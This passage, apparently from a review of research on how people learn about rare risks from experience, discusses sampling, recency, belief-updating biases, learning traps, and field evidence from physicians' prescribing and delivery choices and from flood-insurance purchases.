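The split also appeared after individual outcomes. In the first experiment, students put the chance of a loss at 18% just after a loss and at 28% otherwise. Yet they were slightly more cautious after a loss, taking the gamble 74% of the time, compared with 81% otherwise. This difference in caution was not quite statistically reliable, but a similar one appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 40 people and 400 rounds. They also found the split outside the laboratory, in a survey about suicide bombings.

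Barron and Ursino (2013) likewise found that people overweighted rare events in their judged probabilities and underweighted them in their choices. In the experiment with 40 people, though, those who judged the bad outcome more likely took the gamble less often, so the estimates had some bearing on the choices.

Barron and Yechiam suggest that estimates and choices draw on memory in different ways. Rare events are striking and come to mind easily when someone asks how common they are, which raises the estimate. Random errors also tend to raise estimates, because an estimate of a small probability has more room to be too high than too low. But a choice may depend on just a few recalled cases, and these usually include no rare event. Someone can therefore recall the right rate on average and still neglect the risk in most decisions, as the sampling example in the previous section showed.

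This makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. An analyst who assumed that these students were minimising their average losses would conclude that they thought the loss of 20 had a probability below 15%, but the students said it was 27%. Telling them the true probability would correct their stated estimate, but it would give them no reason to take the risk less often.

### Too few observations

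The simplest explanation for the neglect is that people stop sampling too soon. In the 2004 experiment, the median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each button. A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many, and 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Eighteen of the 25 students given a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the prize.

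The outcomes people saw affected their choices. When the rare outcome was bad, people who saw it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw it at least as often as expected. Searches were similarly short in the data pooled by Wulff and colleagues, with a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes.

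People may stop early because small samples make choices feel easier. With few draws, chance can make the options look very different. Wulff and colleagues found that the options' average payoffs differed by a median of about 40% in the samples people drew, compared with 19% for the true averages in described problems. Stopping early may be unwise, but it isn't a mistake in how people learn from the outcomes they see. A student who draws seven outcomes and never sees the prize has good reason to think the prize is unlikely.

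Some researchers have argued that this accounts for the whole gap. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar proposed that people may even overweight the frequencies they have seen. If someone has seen a 10% event only 4% of the time and treats it as 7%, they will appear to underweight it. Attempts to measure how people weight observed frequencies have had mixed results. Of the analyses Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 reported underweighting, 14 reported overweighting, and a few others were in between or inconclusive.

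Still, missing information can't be the only cause. Wulff and colleagues looked at cases where someone's sample closely matched the true odds, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check. In earlier studies, other researchers forced people to draw large samples or made the samples representative. The gaps they found ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 percentage points and averaged 14.8, though Wulff and colleagues warn that some of these methods change how people sample. Barron and Ursino still found a gap when they let people see the entire set of possible outcomes, which eliminated sampling error.

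This account is even harder to reconcile with results from full feedback, where people still neglect rare events after a hundred rounds of seeing every outcome. The students in Erev, Ert and colleagues' experiment had also read the exact odds.

### Recency

Perhaps people see enough outcomes but give the latest ones too much weight. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so someone who relies on those will usually overlook it. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this in 2004, when they split each person's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of final choices, and the earlier half 59%.

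Later results were mixed. Of the 21 results that Wulff and colleagues compiled, 10 showed recency, 9 showed no effect of order and 2 showed the reverse, with early draws counting for more. In their own analysis of the pooled data, recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing and disappeared when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, which may explain the mixed results.

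If recency came from fading memory, fixed samples should have shown more of it, because they tended to be longer. One alternative is that people stop sampling once an option looks clearly better. The last few draws will then tend to favour the option they choose, even if they weight every draw equally. Wulff and colleagues do not think this explanation is established, and they also consider the possibility that people who must decide when to stop keep re-evaluating the options. Whatever the explanation, studies with fixed samples have found gaps of around 15 to 20 points, so neglect of rare events doesn't depend on recency, at least in the sampling set-up.

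### Adjustment against sampling

When people choose repeatedly and see the outcome each time, the dispute is between two of the update rules. Under the adjustment rule, people neglect rare events because their learning rate is high, while under random sampling they do so because they recall only a few cases.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which 246 online workers chose repeatedly among three keys and saw what all three would have paid. One key was safe. Another gave a modest gain 97% of the time and a loss of 20 otherwise, and the third gave a loss of 20 twice as often. The experimenters varied a "tax" on the medium-risk key, and each person played 100 rounds at each of two or three tax levels.

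Spektor and Wulff had fitted the adjustment rule to these data and concluded that there were two kinds of people. About a third had learning rates of at least 0.85, so they responded to little beyond the last outcome. The rest had learning rates close to zero. On this account, the short-sighted minority causes most of the neglect.

Erev and colleagues tested that conclusion by keeping Spektor and Wulff's rule for turning estimates into choices and replacing only the running estimate with a random sample of past rounds. They fitted both models to each person's choices at some tax levels and predicted the same person's choices at another. The sampling model predicted better for 157 of the 246 people (64%). It also predicted better when they fitted both models to the first half of a block of rounds and predicted the second half.

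The adjustment model went wrong mainly by exaggerating recency. In a typical case, people chose an option 16 percentage points more often right after it had given the best payoff than after other rounds. The sampling model predicted about the same difference, but the adjustment model predicted 41 points. Individual reactions to the last outcome also did not fall into two distinct groups. When Erev and colleagues fitted one learning rate to each of the three experimental groups, they got 0.01, 0.02 and 0.99, although the groups differed mainly in what the safe key paid. The sample sizes estimated for the sampling model were much more stable, at 20, 20 and 10.

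A sample of 10 or 20 recalled rounds is small for an event with a probability of 3%. Ten rounds include no such event 74% of the time, and twenty include none 54% of the time.

This result favours sampling but does not rule out adjustment. Neither model included habit, and people repeated their choices in around 80% of rounds, far more than either model predicted. The simulations in the previous section showed that leaving out habit distorts the adjustment model much more than the sampling model, so some of the sampling model's lead could come from this omission. The adjustment model also predicted better for about a third of the participants.

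Prediction contests also support the idea that people rely on small samples. In one that Hertwig and Erev describe, teams tried to predict choices in problems they had not seen. All the leading models for experienced risks assumed that people recall about five past outcomes of each option, whereas the best model for described risks assumed that people overweight rare events. A later contest, run by Erev, Ert and colleagues, covered both kinds of decision. The best 12 of its 25 entries were all variants of the organisers' own model, which combines the options' average values with small samples. The organisers had published that model in advance and many entrants built on it, so the 12 results are not fully independent evidence.

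### The wavy recency effect

Even if people rely on a few past cases, they may look for a pattern rather than pick cases at random. They may consult only earlier occasions that resemble the present one, as in the similarity rule. If so, their reaction to a rare event should change in an unusual way over the following rounds.

Erev presents data from 128 people who each chose 100 times between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. After every choice, they saw the results of both options. People were least likely to choose the option that would be better if the rare outcome recurred three rounds after it had occurred, and most likely to choose it 11 to 16 rounds after. When the rare outcome was a loss, for example, they were most likely to gamble soon after it and least likely about a dozen rounds later. Researchers call this pattern the *wavy recency effect*.

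Neither the adjustment rule nor random sampling predicts such a wave. The similarity rule explains the low point, because a recent loss leaves few matching occasions and so tends to make the gamble look safer. But a rule that always uses the last three outcomes doesn't explain why caution takes 11 rounds or more to peak, since the loss drops out of the sequence after three. People may match on sequences of different lengths. Each person would then stay bold until the loss left their own sequence, after which it would count as one more bad result among many matching cases. Average caution would rise gradually as more people reached that point.

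The rule also has trouble with the first choice after a loss. If people match on the last three outcomes, they should become bolder straight away, but Barron and Yechiam found slightly more caution, and Erev and colleagues likewise found that people leaned towards whichever option had just paid best. These findings are compatible with the wave, whose low point comes two rounds later, but they suggest that people also react briefly to the latest outcome in a way that pattern-seeking does not explain.

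Yang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) studied the question with a much larger database of 3 million choices made by 8,000 people in 139 studies. They note that earlier work had found that people sometimes repeat and sometimes avoid a choice that led to a good rare event. Their framework allows both the direction and the strength of this reaction to change over later choices. An analyst who checks only the first decision after a rare event could therefore misjudge how the person learns.

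Looking for patterns makes sense if the world might be changing. The environment did not change in most of these experiments, so on this account people neglect rare events because they are too ready to see change. However, studies of environments that do change tend to find that people respond to the changes too little. Erev points out this difficulty but does not resolve it.

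## Other updating errors, and why experience does not correct them

Well before psychologists studied how people learn about rare events from experience, they found that people sometimes overreact to evidence and sometimes underreact. They used simpler tasks, in which people receive one piece of evidence and state how much it changes their mind. Other research explains why such errors, and even some sensible updates, can leave people with false beliefs that years of experience don't correct.

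### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

These errors are easiest to compare on a scale of log-odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. On this scale Bayes' rule becomes addition. The *strength* of a piece of evidence, S, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. A Bayesian adds S to the old log-odds, or subtracts it if the evidence points the other way. To describe people who do something else, researchers put a weight on each part:

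log-odds after = u × (log-odds before) ± w × S

Both weights are 1 for a Bayesian. A person with u below 1 gives too little weight to what they already knew (*base-rate neglect*), and a person with w below 1 gives too little to the new evidence (*conservatism*, or underinference).

Suppose 1% of patients have a certain cancer, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A patient with a positive result has a 15% chance of having the cancer. The estimate rises to 64% with u = 0.5 and falls to 4% with w = 0.5. Because the two errors have opposite effects here, someone who made both could get close to the right answer by accident.

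*On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) points out that almost all the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from problems like this one, with a very low base rate and an accurate test. The evidence for conservatism has a similar gap. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews the research on both, and a later version calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". But in the studies it covers where people saw a single signal, that signal was always fairly strong, pointing to the right answer at least 60% of the time.

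Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested weaker evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They recruited 500 people online and told them about two decks of cards. In the main treatment, one deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades by the same margin. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the percentage chance that it came from each deck. They knew how many cards of each suit each deck contained, but the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions hard to work out. The larger suit's share of its deck varied from just over 50% to 95%. Since the decks were equally likely at the start, this share was also the correct chance that the card came from the deck with more of its suit.

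Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. But they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The curve that fitted best was w = 0.88 × S^(−0.24), which implies the following answers:

| Correct answer | Weight on the evidence (w) | Answer the curve implies |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.0 | 64% |
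| 75% | 0.86 | 72% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

Their explanation is that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their guess towards a middling strength, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. If so, people with a vaguer sense of the strength should make larger errors. The pattern was indeed stronger in earlier rounds and among people who did worse on a short reasoning test. In a follow-up with another 500 people, the starting probability of the green deck was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The same pattern appeared, and the weight on the starting probability was 0.98, so there was very little base-rate neglect.

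Overreacting to one weak signal does little harm, such as leaving someone 52% confident instead of 51%, but the errors from many weak signals can add up. Suppose a clinician thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of liver fails 5% of the time or 10% of the time. A failure is twice as likely under the second possibility, so its strength is 0.69. A success has a 95% chance under the first possibility and 90% under the second, so its strength is 0.054. By Bayes' rule, about 13 successes cancel out one failure. With the weights from the card experiment, the clinician reads the failure almost correctly but treats each success as 1.8 times as informative as it is, so 7 successes are enough.

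A clinician could also become complacent about a rare event this way, without forgetting any cases or relying on a small sample. But this extrapolates a long way from experiments with card decks. Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength, which would slow the clinician's return to confidence.

The pattern does hold in some more realistic settings. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a game progressed. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which are much stronger evidence.

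Augenblick and colleagues studied betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct belief, using a property that any Bayesian's beliefs must have. The sum of the squared changes in a Bayesian's belief p equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Someone who starts at 50% and ends at certainty has reduced uncertainty by 0.25. If they jump there directly, the squared changes also total 0.25, but if they first move up to 60% and back, the total is 0.27. A Bayesian could make one such detour, but an average excess over many events is a sign of overreaction. In data on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of stock index options, beliefs generally moved too much long before the outcome and too little close to it.

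The pattern also depends on what people are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people given the same information underreacted when they inferred the underlying state and overreacted when they forecast what would happen next. If this carries over to medicine, a clinician could change their mind too little about whether a type of liver is risky and too much about whether the next one will fail. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, the pattern may not hold when people are insensitive to several features of the evidence at once. An analyst therefore can't assume that a weight estimated in one task describes the same person in another.

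### Unequal learning rates

The weights above depend on how strong the evidence is. People may also learn different amounts from good and bad news of equal strength. The adjustment rule can represent this with two learning rates, a form that *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* uses:

new estimate = old estimate + η₊ × (prediction error), if the error is positive

new estimate = old estimate + η₋ × (prediction error), if the error is negative

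Take a person with η₊ = 0.2 and η₋ = 0.1 who thinks an option succeeds half the time. A success raises the estimate to 60%, and a failure then lowers it to 54%. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both, the same two outcomes would have left the estimate at 49.5%. If the option's true success rate is p, the estimate settles around

pη₊ / (pη₊ + (1 − p)η₋)

For a liver with a true success rate of 95%, this gives an estimate of 97.4%. The clinician would put the risk of failure at 2.6% instead of 5%, and further cases would not correct the error.

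In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) asked whether people favour good news in general or news that supports the choice they made. These can be distinguished when people also see what the rejected option would have paid, because good news about that option suggests that the choice was wrong. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz summarise evidence that people learn more from positive than negative surprises about the option they chose, and more from negative than positive surprises about the one they rejected. This pattern fits confirmation bias better than optimism. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that learning rates generally show this asymmetry across contexts and species.

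Such a bias can improve choices. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and a person who sees both outcomes has a learning rate of 0.2 for confirming news and 0.1 for disconfirming news. As long as they stick with the better option, their estimates settle around 75% for it and 25% for the other. Both estimates are wrong, but they are 50 points apart instead of 20, so a person whose choices are noisy will pick the worse option less often. Under the softmax rule with a steepness of 5, they would choose the better option about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who knew the true rates.

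In simulations, Lefebvre and colleagues found that learners with a confirmation bias collected more reward than unbiased ones. The advantage shrinks when the options' success rates change over time, according to *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*. This may be because the bias can sustain a mistake. With the numbers above, if a person has settled on what is now the worse option, their estimates drift towards 57% for that option and 43% for the better one, and they keep preferring the worse option until a few random choices correct the estimates.

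A serious objection to the evidence for unequal learning rates is that people who repeat their choices out of habit look like people who ignore bad news. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed the data of Palminteri and colleagues. In the version of the experiment where people saw only the outcome of their own choice, the usual model gave a higher learning rate for good news than for bad. The difference almost disappeared when the model also allowed for a habit that builds up gradually. A model with habit and no asymmetry fitted best in that version and in the one where people saw both outcomes. Some of the asymmetry may still be real, but an estimate from a model that leaves out habit is weak evidence that anyone is discounting bad news.

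### When a bad outcome ends the evidence

Like the clinician who stops accepting a kind of liver after a failure, people often avoid an option that turned out badly and so miss the evidence that could correct their belief. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Risk aversion and resistance to change are usually attributed to people's traits, but *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) explores how this effect could produce them instead.

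For example, someone might choose repeatedly between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 4 half the time and loses 1 the other half. The risky option is better on average, at 1.5. The person knows what the safe option pays, starts with the risky one, and keeps choosing it as long as its average payoff so far is at least 1.

Half of all people lose 1 on the first try and never go back. Another eighth gain 4 and then lose 1 twice, which lowers their average to 0.67, and they also stop. About 75% of people eventually abandon the better option. The other 25% keep choosing it, and their estimate approaches the true average of 1.5.

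Nobody in this example miscalculates. Each person's estimate is the plain average of what they have seen. The trouble is that errors in one direction get corrected and errors in the other don't. Someone who gains 4 on the first try is far too optimistic, but they continue and find out. Someone who loses 1 is too pessimistic and learns nothing more. If people could see what the risky option would have paid after they left it, almost all of them would return, since its average would climb back towards 1.5. (A person who thought about the value of information would also give the risky option more than one try.)

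This can happen even if people don't avoid an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who keep choosing an option, but less often once they think it is worse. A clinician who used to accept half of the livers of a certain kind, but now distrusts them and accepts one in ten, still sees outcomes that could change their mind, but only a fifth as often.

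A research summary titled *Hot Stove Effect* collects evidence from outside such stylised choices. In a 2016 study, Dittmar and Duchin found that senior managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. The hot stove effect predicts this, but hardship may also have made the managers more averse to risk, or they may have overreacted to one vivid episode. Research on trust fits the mechanism more closely. People underestimate how trustworthy others are, and someone who expects to be cheated avoids the dealings that would prove them wrong.

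According to the summary, people can also correct such mistaken beliefs when friends or bosses push them into activities they would otherwise have avoided. A transplant clinician could likewise learn from a colleague who accepts the livers the clinician distrusts, provided the clinician sees how those patients fare and gives their outcomes as much weight as first-hand ones.

### When people don't record what matters

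Avoidance does even more harm when people generalise from the wrong feature. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studies learning traps, which are false beliefs that survive extensive experience. In one of its tasks, described in discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), people repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a blue square package loses 1, opening any other package gains 1, and leaving a package closed gains nothing. Someone who loses by opening a blue square may conclude that all blue packages are bad. They then stop opening blue packages, so they never find out that the blue packages of other shapes are good. If half of packages are blue and half are square, independently of each other, this person earns 0.5 per package on average instead of the 0.75 they would earn by avoiding only blue squares.

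Most people who saw only the outcomes of the packages they opened chose as if just one feature mattered. When people saw the outcome of every package, most used both features. Full feedback corrected the error here because people still noticed both features.

It would not help someone who has stopped noticing one of them. Schwartzstein (2009), in *Selective Attention and Learning*, a working paper whose revised version appeared in 2014, models a person who sees every outcome but records only what seems relevant. His example is a student who tries to predict whether people will be friendly. Everyone is friendly during recreation and nobody is at work, whatever their job. But the student meets professors mostly at work:

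| Share of all encounters | Not a professor | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| At work | 25% | 25% |
| During recreation | 40% | 10% |

A student who remembers each person's occupation and friendliness, but not the setting, will find that non-professors are friendly 62% of the time (0.40/0.65) and professors 29% of the time (0.10/0.35). The student concludes that professors are unfriendly. This is the wrong explanation, but new encounters keep supporting it because the frequencies are accurate.

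In the model, the student records the setting only if

π > b

where π is the probability the student currently gives to the setting being relevant, and b measures how busy the student's mind is. If π starts below b, the student records no settings, so no evidence about them ever accumulates and π stays where it was. Schwartzstein proves that a person with a constant b eventually either always records the variable or never does. The less plausible it seemed at the start, the more likely the second result is.

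This depends on the student drawing conclusions as if nothing were missing from memory. A more sophisticated student might notice that professors are sometimes friendly and sometimes not, and suspect a hidden cause. A student who is sometimes less busy also corrects the error eventually, because they occasionally record the setting. They correct it sooner if what they see is harder to explain without the setting. That difficulty is distinct from the size of the error, so someone can have a large bias and still be slow to discover it.

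Schwartzstein takes one example from Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*. According to Lewis, the people who ran professional baseball teams ignored for decades how often a batter reached base through walks, even though walks help win games. They had a strong incentive to judge batters accurately, and the information was available to anyone. The case fits the theory, but we can't tell from Lewis's account whether selective attention was the cause.

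The same thing could happen with organ offers. Suppose lungs from donors with asthma tended to come from more distant hospitals, and the long journey caused the worse outcomes. A team that remembered the asthma but not the journey would blame the asthma, and its results would seem to confirm this. More results of the same kind would only make the team more certain. To correct the error, someone would have to point out that the journey might matter.

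People who ignore data they consider irrelevant can still discover their mistakes if the data they do consider relevant contradict their beliefs. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) analyses when this happens. The student's error persists because the data on occupation and friendliness fit it perfectly.

### The confirmation trap

A person could also keep choosing an option, see every outcome, and still not learn because they don't recognise failures as failures. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner of this kind can stay with a worse option forever.

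Their learner chooses among several options, each of which either succeeds or fails. It represents its belief about each option's success rate as a Beta distribution, which it updates by adding to counts of successes and failures. To choose, the learner draws one random success rate from each belief and picks the option with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. Without distortion, this method finds the best option and loses little reward while doing so.

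Write m for the success rate that the learner currently expects from the chosen option. The theorem needs these conditions:

1. The learner always perceives a success as a success.
2. The learner perceives a failure as a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1.
3. There is always some chance that a failure passes for a success, at least γm for some positive γ.
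4. The starting belief about every rival option includes the equivalent of more than one failure.

Now take any option k that is worse than the best one by Δ. The theorem states that

P(the learner chooses k in every round and perceives only successes) = ρ > 0

and that the expected total loss after T rounds is therefore at least ρ × Δ × T. An undistorted learner's loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the distorted learner's does not.

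The second condition, which matters most, requires people to discount failures *more* than in proportion to their confidence. With C = 1, p = 2 and a starting belief worth two successes and one failure, 1 − m is 1/3, so a failure at first registers with probability at most 1/9. After ten perceived successes, it registers with probability at most 1/169. Even if every outcome were a failure, these chances would add up to less than 0.4 over an endless run, so the learner may well never notice one.

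With p = 1, which is discounting in simple proportion, the limits would be 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Their sum grows without bound, so the proof no longer works. The fourth condition plays a similar role for switching by making a very high draw for a rival so unlikely that the chances of leaving option k also have a finite sum.

The probability ρ can be large. In one simulation, the options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the learners began by favouring the first. After 1,000 rounds, the distorted learners had lost 17 times as much as undistorted ones. In a batch of 4,000 runs, 1,824 learners locked onto an option that succeeded only half the time. Another simulation had two options, which succeeded 30% and 70% of the time. There, 79% of learners got stuck on the worse option when their initial belief about the better one included five failures. So people who already have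 a low opinion of the better option are most at risk of getting stuck.

We can conclude much less about real people from the theorem. Biechy and colleagues write that their simulations "do not validate these behavioral dynamics in human users". Nobody has shown, even in the experiments on unequal learning rates, that people discount failures as steeply as the second condition requires. Under fixed learning rates, a failure lowers the estimate by η₋ times its current value, so failures have the *largest* effect when confidence is highest. Such a learner ends up too optimistic, but failures continue to lower its estimate.

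A less extreme error may also be enough to stall learning. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* considers people whose expectations influence how much pain they feel. This distortion alone would only slow their beliefs' movement towards the truth. But if they also learn less from experiences that contradict their expectations, a false belief can persist or even grow.

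The learner in the theorem also has no colleagues, published data or auditor, and perceives each outcome in isolation and immediately. A clinician can attribute a patient's poor recovery to bad luck, but would find it harder to mistake a failed graft for a successful one. The trap is therefore more plausible where outcomes are ambiguous, as when a patient does somewhat worse than expected and several things could explain it.

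## How doctors, households and officials react to recent cases

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and can tell when people react too strongly to an outcome. Outside the laboratory, a new case is also new evidence, so some reaction is justified. A researcher who finds that doctors prescribe a drug less after a patient bleeds still has to ask whether a Bayesian with the same experience would also have prescribed it less.

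The size of the reaction rarely settles this, because the correct size depends on a prior that nobody recorded. The timing is more useful. When the risk is stable and the cases are similar, the Bayesian benchmark ignores their order, so a failure five cases ago should count exactly as much as one in the latest case. The reaction should also weaken only as new cases accumulate, and not simply because time passes. If doctors respond to the latest case but not to the one before it, or if their caution wears off before they have seen anything new, they are departing from the benchmark whatever their prior was. (This changes if they have reason to think the risk itself varies.)

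### After a bad outcome

Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but it can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) searched Ontario health records for physicians who had a patient with either a major bleed while taking warfarin or a stroke while not taking it. For each physician, they compared two other patients, the last one admitted in the 90 days before the event and the first one discharged in the 90 days after it. A physician's lasting preference for or against warfarin can't explain a difference in prescribing between the two.

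The 530 physicians who had a patient with a bleed gave warfarin to 48.5% of the patients they treated before the bleed and 41.9% of those they treated after it. The researchers repeated the comparison with patients discharged later in the year. The table shows the odds of receiving warfarin relative to the odds before the bleed, adjusted for the patients' own risks, so 1 means no change.

| Days after the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
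|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

A value of 0.60 corresponds to a fall from 48% of patients to about 36%. The first figure for bleeds is borderline statistically significant, and the other three are clearly significant. None of the figures for strokes differs significantly from 1. The physicians' prescribing of ACE inhibitors, another kind of heart drug, did not change after either event, so they had not become reluctant to prescribe in general.

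A Bayesian with equal experience of both risks would raise their estimate of stroke risk after a stroke without warfarin about as much as their estimate of bleeding risk after a bleed with it. If they minded both harms equally, they should prescribe less warfarin after a bleed and more after a stroke, by roughly similar amounts. These physicians seem to have reacted only to the bleed. But the study had a good chance of detecting a reaction to strokes only if the odds of prescribing rose by 30% or more, and the last two estimates are in the direction expected of a Bayesian. Choudhry and colleagues also suggest that physicians regret harm they caused more than harm they failed to prevent. A physician with that preference could react unequally without any false belief.

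More than 90% of the patients were at high risk of stroke by the guidelines of the time, so the physicians were probably moving away from good care. It is impossible to say whether they moved further than the evidence justified, because nobody knows what they believed beforehand or how many of their decisions were close calls.

Childbirth allows a sharper test because physicians attend many deliveries, each either vaginal or caesarean. In 2021 the health economist Manasvini Singh published an analysis of more than 86,000 deliveries at two hospitals, comparing what physicians did after a complicated delivery with what they did after an uncomplicated one of the same type. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021), complications in a vaginal birth made physicians up to 3.6% more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient, and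 complications in a caesarean made them up to 3.4% more likely to deliver the next patient's baby vaginally.

*Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary on the study, reports that only complications in the immediately preceding delivery had this effect, and that those two, three or four patients earlier did not. The effect was slightly larger when the two deliveries were within 20 hours of each other, and it vanished when they were more than 72 hours apart. A Bayesian would give the earlier complications the same weight as the latest one, so this pattern is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating under any prior.

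The effect remained after Singh accounted for fatigue, the number of patients and the similarity between the two patients. This makes it harder to defend the switches as a response to whatever caused the last complication still being present, such as an exhausted team. Switching after a complication also led to slightly worse results for mothers and babies, including a higher chance of death, which suggests that at least some of the switches were mistakes.

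In The Conversation, Singh offers "win-stay/lose-shift" as one possible explanation, in which people stick with a method until it goes wrong and then change. This resembles the adjustment rule with a learning rate close to 1. The physicians followed it only weakly, since they didn't switch after every complication, as someone following it strictly would. Li and Colby note that more experienced physicians relied on win-stay/lose-shift more.

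### After a diagnosis

A case can change a doctor's later decisions even when nothing went wrong with the treatment. In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly (2021) examined 416,720 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with shortness of breath, which can be a sign of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Ly compared how often the same physicians tested for embolism before and after diagnosing one.

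In the first ten days after the diagnosis, physicians tested 1.4 percentage points more of their patients than in the ten days before it. The average testing rate was 9%, so this was a relative rise of about 15%. The patients' recorded risk factors had not changed. Physicians also did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays, which are unrelated to embolism.

Ly could not reliably distinguish testing in any later ten-day period from its earlier level, and concluded that the increase does not persist. But the margins of error for the later periods all include the initial 1.4-point increase, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. Over the full 60 days after the diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before. If visits were evenly spread, this implies an average rise of nearly 0.8 points over the last 50 days, although the 1.4 and 0.87 estimates use different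 baselines.

The initial jump is not obviously too large. Physicians diagnosed an embolism in 1.2% of these visits. Someone whose estimate of 1.2% rested on about 550 patients should raise it to about 1.4% after seeing one more embolism, also a relative rise of 15%. A quick return to normal would be stronger evidence of bias. The average physician in the data saw about two breathless patients a month, so by the eleventh day they would typically have seen at most one more, which is far too little evidence for a Bayesian to reverse the revision.

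Ly also can't tell whether the extra tests were excessive or made up for earlier undertesting. The share of tests that find an embolism would normally help, but the study's comparison starts from a diagnosis, so the period before it has no diagnosed embolisms by design.

Goldstein, Shurtz and Zeltzer (2023) found an even briefer reaction. After doctors saw a patient with newly diagnosed cancer, they ordered about 5% more of the common tests in the visits that followed, but only for about an hour. A belief about how common a disease is shouldn't fade that quickly, so mood or heightened alertness seems a better explanation than learning. An analyst who fitted an update rule to these doctors' records might still mistake them for very fast learners.

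### After a flood

Home insurance in the United States doesn't cover flooding, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate flood insurance. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for homes that have flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, linked insurance records to 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007 and compared flooded communities with unflooded ones in the same state. Given a community's geography, the year a flood arrives is close to random, and insurance purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood.

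The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood and was 9% above its pre-flood level a year later. It then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level.

Flood histories are public, so Gallagher could calculate what a Bayesian who knew them would believe. The median county had three large floods in 18 years, or about eight in 50. As a rough example, suppose two communities each have eight floods in 50 years on record, and only one of them floods the next year. Going by the counts alone, the community that flooded should estimate its yearly chance of a flood at 9 in 51, which is 12.5% higher than the other's 8 in 51. If each then has one flood over the next nine years, the estimates become 10 in 60 and 9 in 60, and the gap is still 11%. A Bayesian's reaction would therefore barely fade, but the homeowners' reaction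 disappeared.

The size of the jump is harder to judge, because we don't know how many more people buy insurance when their estimate of the risk rises by an eighth. Gallagher estimated that relationship from the data, but the benchmark still could not match both the jump and the speed of the decline. In every version of the model that fitted acceptably, the best fit gave older floods less weight. These models multiply a flood's weight by a constant δ every year, much as the adjustment rule does with past outcomes. If δ were 0.8, a flood would have 13% of its original weight after nine years.

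Insurance purchases in a town can also decline without anyone forgetting a flood. People move away, and newcomers may know nothing about floods before they arrived. Gallagher puts the average migration rate at 5.5% a year, which would replace about 40% of residents in nine years. He simulated people who give equal weight to every flood since they moved in and ignore earlier ones. For many starting beliefs, he could not reject this model.

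The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, as the migration account predicts, but they did not jump more in counties with more newcomers. The records don't show which households dropped their insurance, so they can rule out that all residents are fully informed Bayesians, but not that individual residents update correctly on the few years they have seen.

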